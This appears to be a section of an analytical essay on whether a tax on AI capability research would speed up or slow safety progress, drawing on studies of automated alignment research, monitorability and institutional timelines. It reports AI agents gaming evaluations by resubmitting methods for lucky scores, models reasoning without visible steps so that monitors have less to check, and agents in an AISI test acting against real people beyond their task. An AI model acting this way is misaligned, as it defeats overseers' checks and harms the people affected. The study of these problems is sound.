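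The difference in cost between AI agents and human researchers may matter more than the contest. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip used for training, and a human researcher cost $150. If the same money could buy a developer 37.5 times as much of all the research that needs dedicated resources, the safety yield in Gan's calibration would rise about 3.6-fold. This estimate is very generous because it assumes that AI can do all of that research as well as people can, and that the extra compute to run the experiments is equally cheap.

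A test closer to real practice went almost as well. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to choose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the audit covered just the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

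An earlier experiment also found quick progress on a problem with a clear score. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine AI agents looked for ways to make a model perform as well as one trained on correct labels, without using those labels. They closed 97 percent of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in total.

### Work that is hard to check

In all these successes, a program or a benchmark can quickly check whether an attempt worked. Much of safety research can't be checked this way, because someone has to decide which problems matter, whether an experiment tests the right thing, and whether a reassuring result is good evidence of safety.

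*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one part of this judgment. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree with those preferences 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

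Even the 60 percent may be partly luck. A model that guessed would score at least that well on 92 pairs about 4 percent of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested many models. The human judgments used as the standard are not very reliable either, since researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little computation and could not search the web. More time might improve both scores.

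Strength at other work does not seem to carry over to this benchmark. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people. One small benchmark can't settle whether judgment rises automatically with general capability, but these results don't support the idea.

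Poor judgment could make automated research misleading as well as slow. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that it could produce a convincing but mistaken case that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AI agents doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. In the models, this would mean people overestimate S, the stock of safety knowledge. A tax would not help if researchers used the extra time to produce more of these mistakes, but it might if they used the time to find them.

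*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the charity Arcadia Impact, describes similar difficulties and uses three case studies to argue for better tools for inspecting automated research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. No cheating method was among the reported results, but the researchers warn that an agent more intent on high scores could manipulate the evaluation itself.

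They also expect progress to slow as the failures become harder to observe. Half an hour of training can test a fix for sycophancy, but a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for days may take many long experiments to study. Feedback is easier to get in capability research, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability even when AI does both. In the threshold model, this is a reason to expect g to stay below the speed of the firms and to fall further behind as tasks get longer.

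### Tied to capability or to the calendar

The results on automated research suggest that safety progress depends more on capability than Fudenberg and Koh's constant g implies. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could do the research because a company had built a capable enough model. A tax that delayed that model by four months would also have delayed the research by about four months.

A capable AI researcher produces new results for as long as someone runs it, so capability raises the amount learned per month, and the total still depends on time. This does not quite match the formula S = a·t + b·F from the previous section, in which capability adds a fixed amount of knowledge however long developers spend at each level. It is closer to the variant of Gan's model in which the yield rises during the takeoff period, and to the burst of progress that Bostrom expects once researchers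 have the real system.

A delay removes more hazard if it begins after safety research has sped up. At Gan's fitted rate, a delay of 4.1 months adds 0.35 to the stock of knowledge, which removes 30 percent of later hazard. If AI researchers have tripled the rate by the time the delay begins, the same delay adds 1.06 and removes 65 percent. But nobody has shown that the rate will triple, and in Gan's model a tripling alone doesn't justify putting off a pause.

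The same experiments also show that the agents drew on knowledge people had built up slowly, over many years. Of the agents' methods against sycophancy, 98 percent were versions of a single approach that built on published human research. In a trial without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29. Each condition was run only once, so the size of that difference is unreliable.

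Some safety progress seems to depend mainly on how hard companies try. Testers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system they tested was still vulnerable.

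Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* attributes models' resistance to jailbreaks to investment in safeguards rather than greater capability, which accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation across models. If this holds for other kinds of safety work, a tax on capability research would not slow safety much, provided companies kept spending on safeguards. But without that spending, more time would not help much either, so this evidence favours Gan's version of safety research, in which progress depends on the resources a developer devotes to it.

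Measurements like the 40-fold figure are also hard to translate into hazard. If danger fell in proportion to the time an attacker needs, the improvement would cut danger by 97.5 percent and add ln 40, or 3.7, to safety knowledge, as much as 43 months of research at Gan's fitted rate. But a determined attacker can easily spend a few more hours, and jailbreaks mostly concern people misusing AI, while Gan's figure concerns AI taking over, so few people would conclude that the danger of a takeover has fallen that much.

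### Protections that weaken as models improve

Safety knowledge can also lose value, as in Gan's variant with fading. The best evidence for this concerns oversight. Developers commonly use one AI system to check another's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. Written reasoning is especially convenient because people can read it without the interpretability tools needed to follow what happens inside the model.

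In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI had warned in May that this might happen. The results come from pre-release tests of frontier models, the systems that a tax would be meant to slow.

One measurement is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. The hardest problems that models tested earlier could solve this way would take a strong student about 6 minutes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports a figure of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems are tidier than most of what agents do. Still, if models can do more without writing out their reasoning, monitors that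 rely on it have less to check.

In these tests, monitoring became harder as models became more capable. This fits Gan's assumption that knowledge becomes less useful as capability advances, not simply as time passes. For example, a method for reading a model's reasoning would stay useful during a pause but not after the next model arrived.

To see what fading does to a tax, let v be the speed at which capability advances, σ the knowledge gained each month and d the rate of fading per unit of capability. Dividing Gan's equation for knowledge by v gives

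dS/dF = σ/v − d·S

If developers advance capabilities at a steady speed v, safety knowledge approaches σ/(d·v), where σ is the rate at which new knowledge is produced and d is the rate at which existing knowledge fades per unit of capability progress. Slowing to two thirds of that speed raises this level by half. When knowledge fades quickly, protection therefore depends mostly on developers' current speed, and an earlier delay has little effect.

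If d were 3 instead of Gan's ln 2, only 5 percent of early safety knowledge would still be useful at the end, instead of half. This would make a constant tax less effective, because developers under it cross the last, most dangerous levels at almost their old speed. A tax that rose with compute would lose less of its effect.

AISI's findings do not give a value for d, because they concern one group of protections and researchers may find replacements. One could also model them as a faster rise in h(F), the hazard of operating AI, since a system that people can't monitor well is more dangerous to run. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that losing the ability to monitor systems matters because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, so they rely on monitoring them.

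### How many people work on safety

The supply of researchers should also affect the rate of safety progress. MATS, one of the main training programmes, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. For the summer 2026 cohort, about 600 applicants reached the third stage of selection for the empirical research streams alone. Evidently more people want to do this work than the programme can train, so a lack of money and mentors may limit growth more than a lack of interest does.

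However, fellowships add new researchers, while the models require an estimate of how much knowledge those researchers produce. If a fellow takes two years to become productive, a tax that delays dangerous AI by 4.1 months would give only a small part of the next cohort time to start useful work before that AI arrives. A longer delay would give whole cohorts enough time. This part of safety progress takes time and is hard to speed up with more compute.

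Counting publications is no simpler. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort papers on AI ethics and safety by their titles and abstracts. Its ethics labels closely matched those in an earlier study by Roytburg and Miller, but its safety category was narrower, because theirs included work on robustness and on explaining what models do. The number of safety papers, and probably its growth, therefore depends on which topics count as safety. Even an agreed count would be a poor measure of hazard, since one good method could matter more than many papers.

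A tax affects compute more directly than any other resource. With AI agents that do research at $4 an hour, safety's small share of compute matters more relative to headcount, and a tax that also applied to safety would do more damage.

### How long institutions take

Calendar time should matter most for institutions, because people need time to negotiate access, hire staff and agree on rules.

| Institution | Start | Later step | Time between |
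|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's testing of frontier models | Testing begins, November 2023 | First public report on trends, December 2025 | 25 months |
| METR's company-level risk assessments | Plan to extend them across the industry, November 2025 | Assessment at Anthropic published, November 2026 | 12 months |
| AISI's security after an incident | Incident reported, August 2026 | Most testing resumed, by 1 October 2026 | Under 2 months |

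METR described its plan in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), after evaluating GPT-5 and reviewing a risk report by Anthropic. A year later, it had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its conclusions, which is quick for an organisation with no legal power to demand entry. This still falls short of the audits Amodei wants, because Anthropic chose to admit METR and could remove whatever it considered confidential.

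AISI had begun testing and built up expertise before it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In October 2026, almost three years after the first tests, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* reported that recent capability progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk.

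These times are long compared with the delays that a moderate tax would cause. A 100 percent tax would delay development by 4.1 months, about a third of the time METR took to go from its plan to a published assessment. Even a 550 percent tax would delay it by only 12 months. An institution first planned when the tax starts would probably come too late to use most of the delay, while one that is nearly ready could benefit from a few months. In the formula S = a·t + b·F, institutional knowledge belongs mainly in a, but it arrives in large steps instead of a little each month.

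Capability also affects when institutions act. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of the institute's own tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. Within weeks, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It made these changes because capable agents had exposed a problem. With weaker agents, the same period might have passed without anyone seeing a reason to change.
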